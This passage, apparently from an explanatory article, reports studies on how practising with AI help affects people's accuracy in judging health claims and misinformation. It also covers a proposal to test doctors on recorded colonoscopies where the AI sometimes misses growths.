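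Nobody has run the full protocol. The September 2026 version of the paper includes a related study in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence first, and the rest practised with sources but no AI. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned to judge 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

Straight after practice, people in the answer-first group judged 88.6% of claims correctly with AI and 69.2% without it. In the evidence-first group, the figures were 92.1% and 64.3%. Everyone had the AI for the first four claims and not for the last four, so tiredness could have widened these gaps and practice could have narrowed them.

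On the later test, the odds of a correct answer were about 21% lower in the evidence-first group than in the answer-first group, though the confidence interval just included no difference. This result is a reason not to assume that people learn more when they have to look at the evidence first. The study had no group without extra practice, so it can't show whether anyone became better or worse at checking claims.

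The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about who will catch AI's mistakes, because its AI never made any. Trattner recommends including wrong answers in experiments meant to measure whether people catch them.

In a four-week study by Anku Rani and colleagues, people discussed possible misinformation with an AI system. They judged claims more accurately with its help, but their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items right after using the AI fell over the four weeks. The study had no group that never used AI, so it is hard to say whether the AI caused the decline.

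Trattner advises against taking a tool away during real, high-stakes decisions. A hospital could instead test its doctors on recorded colonoscopies they had not seen, with the AI's marks on only some of them. The test would need to include recordings in which the AI had missed a growth, since the patient then depends on the doctor to spot it.
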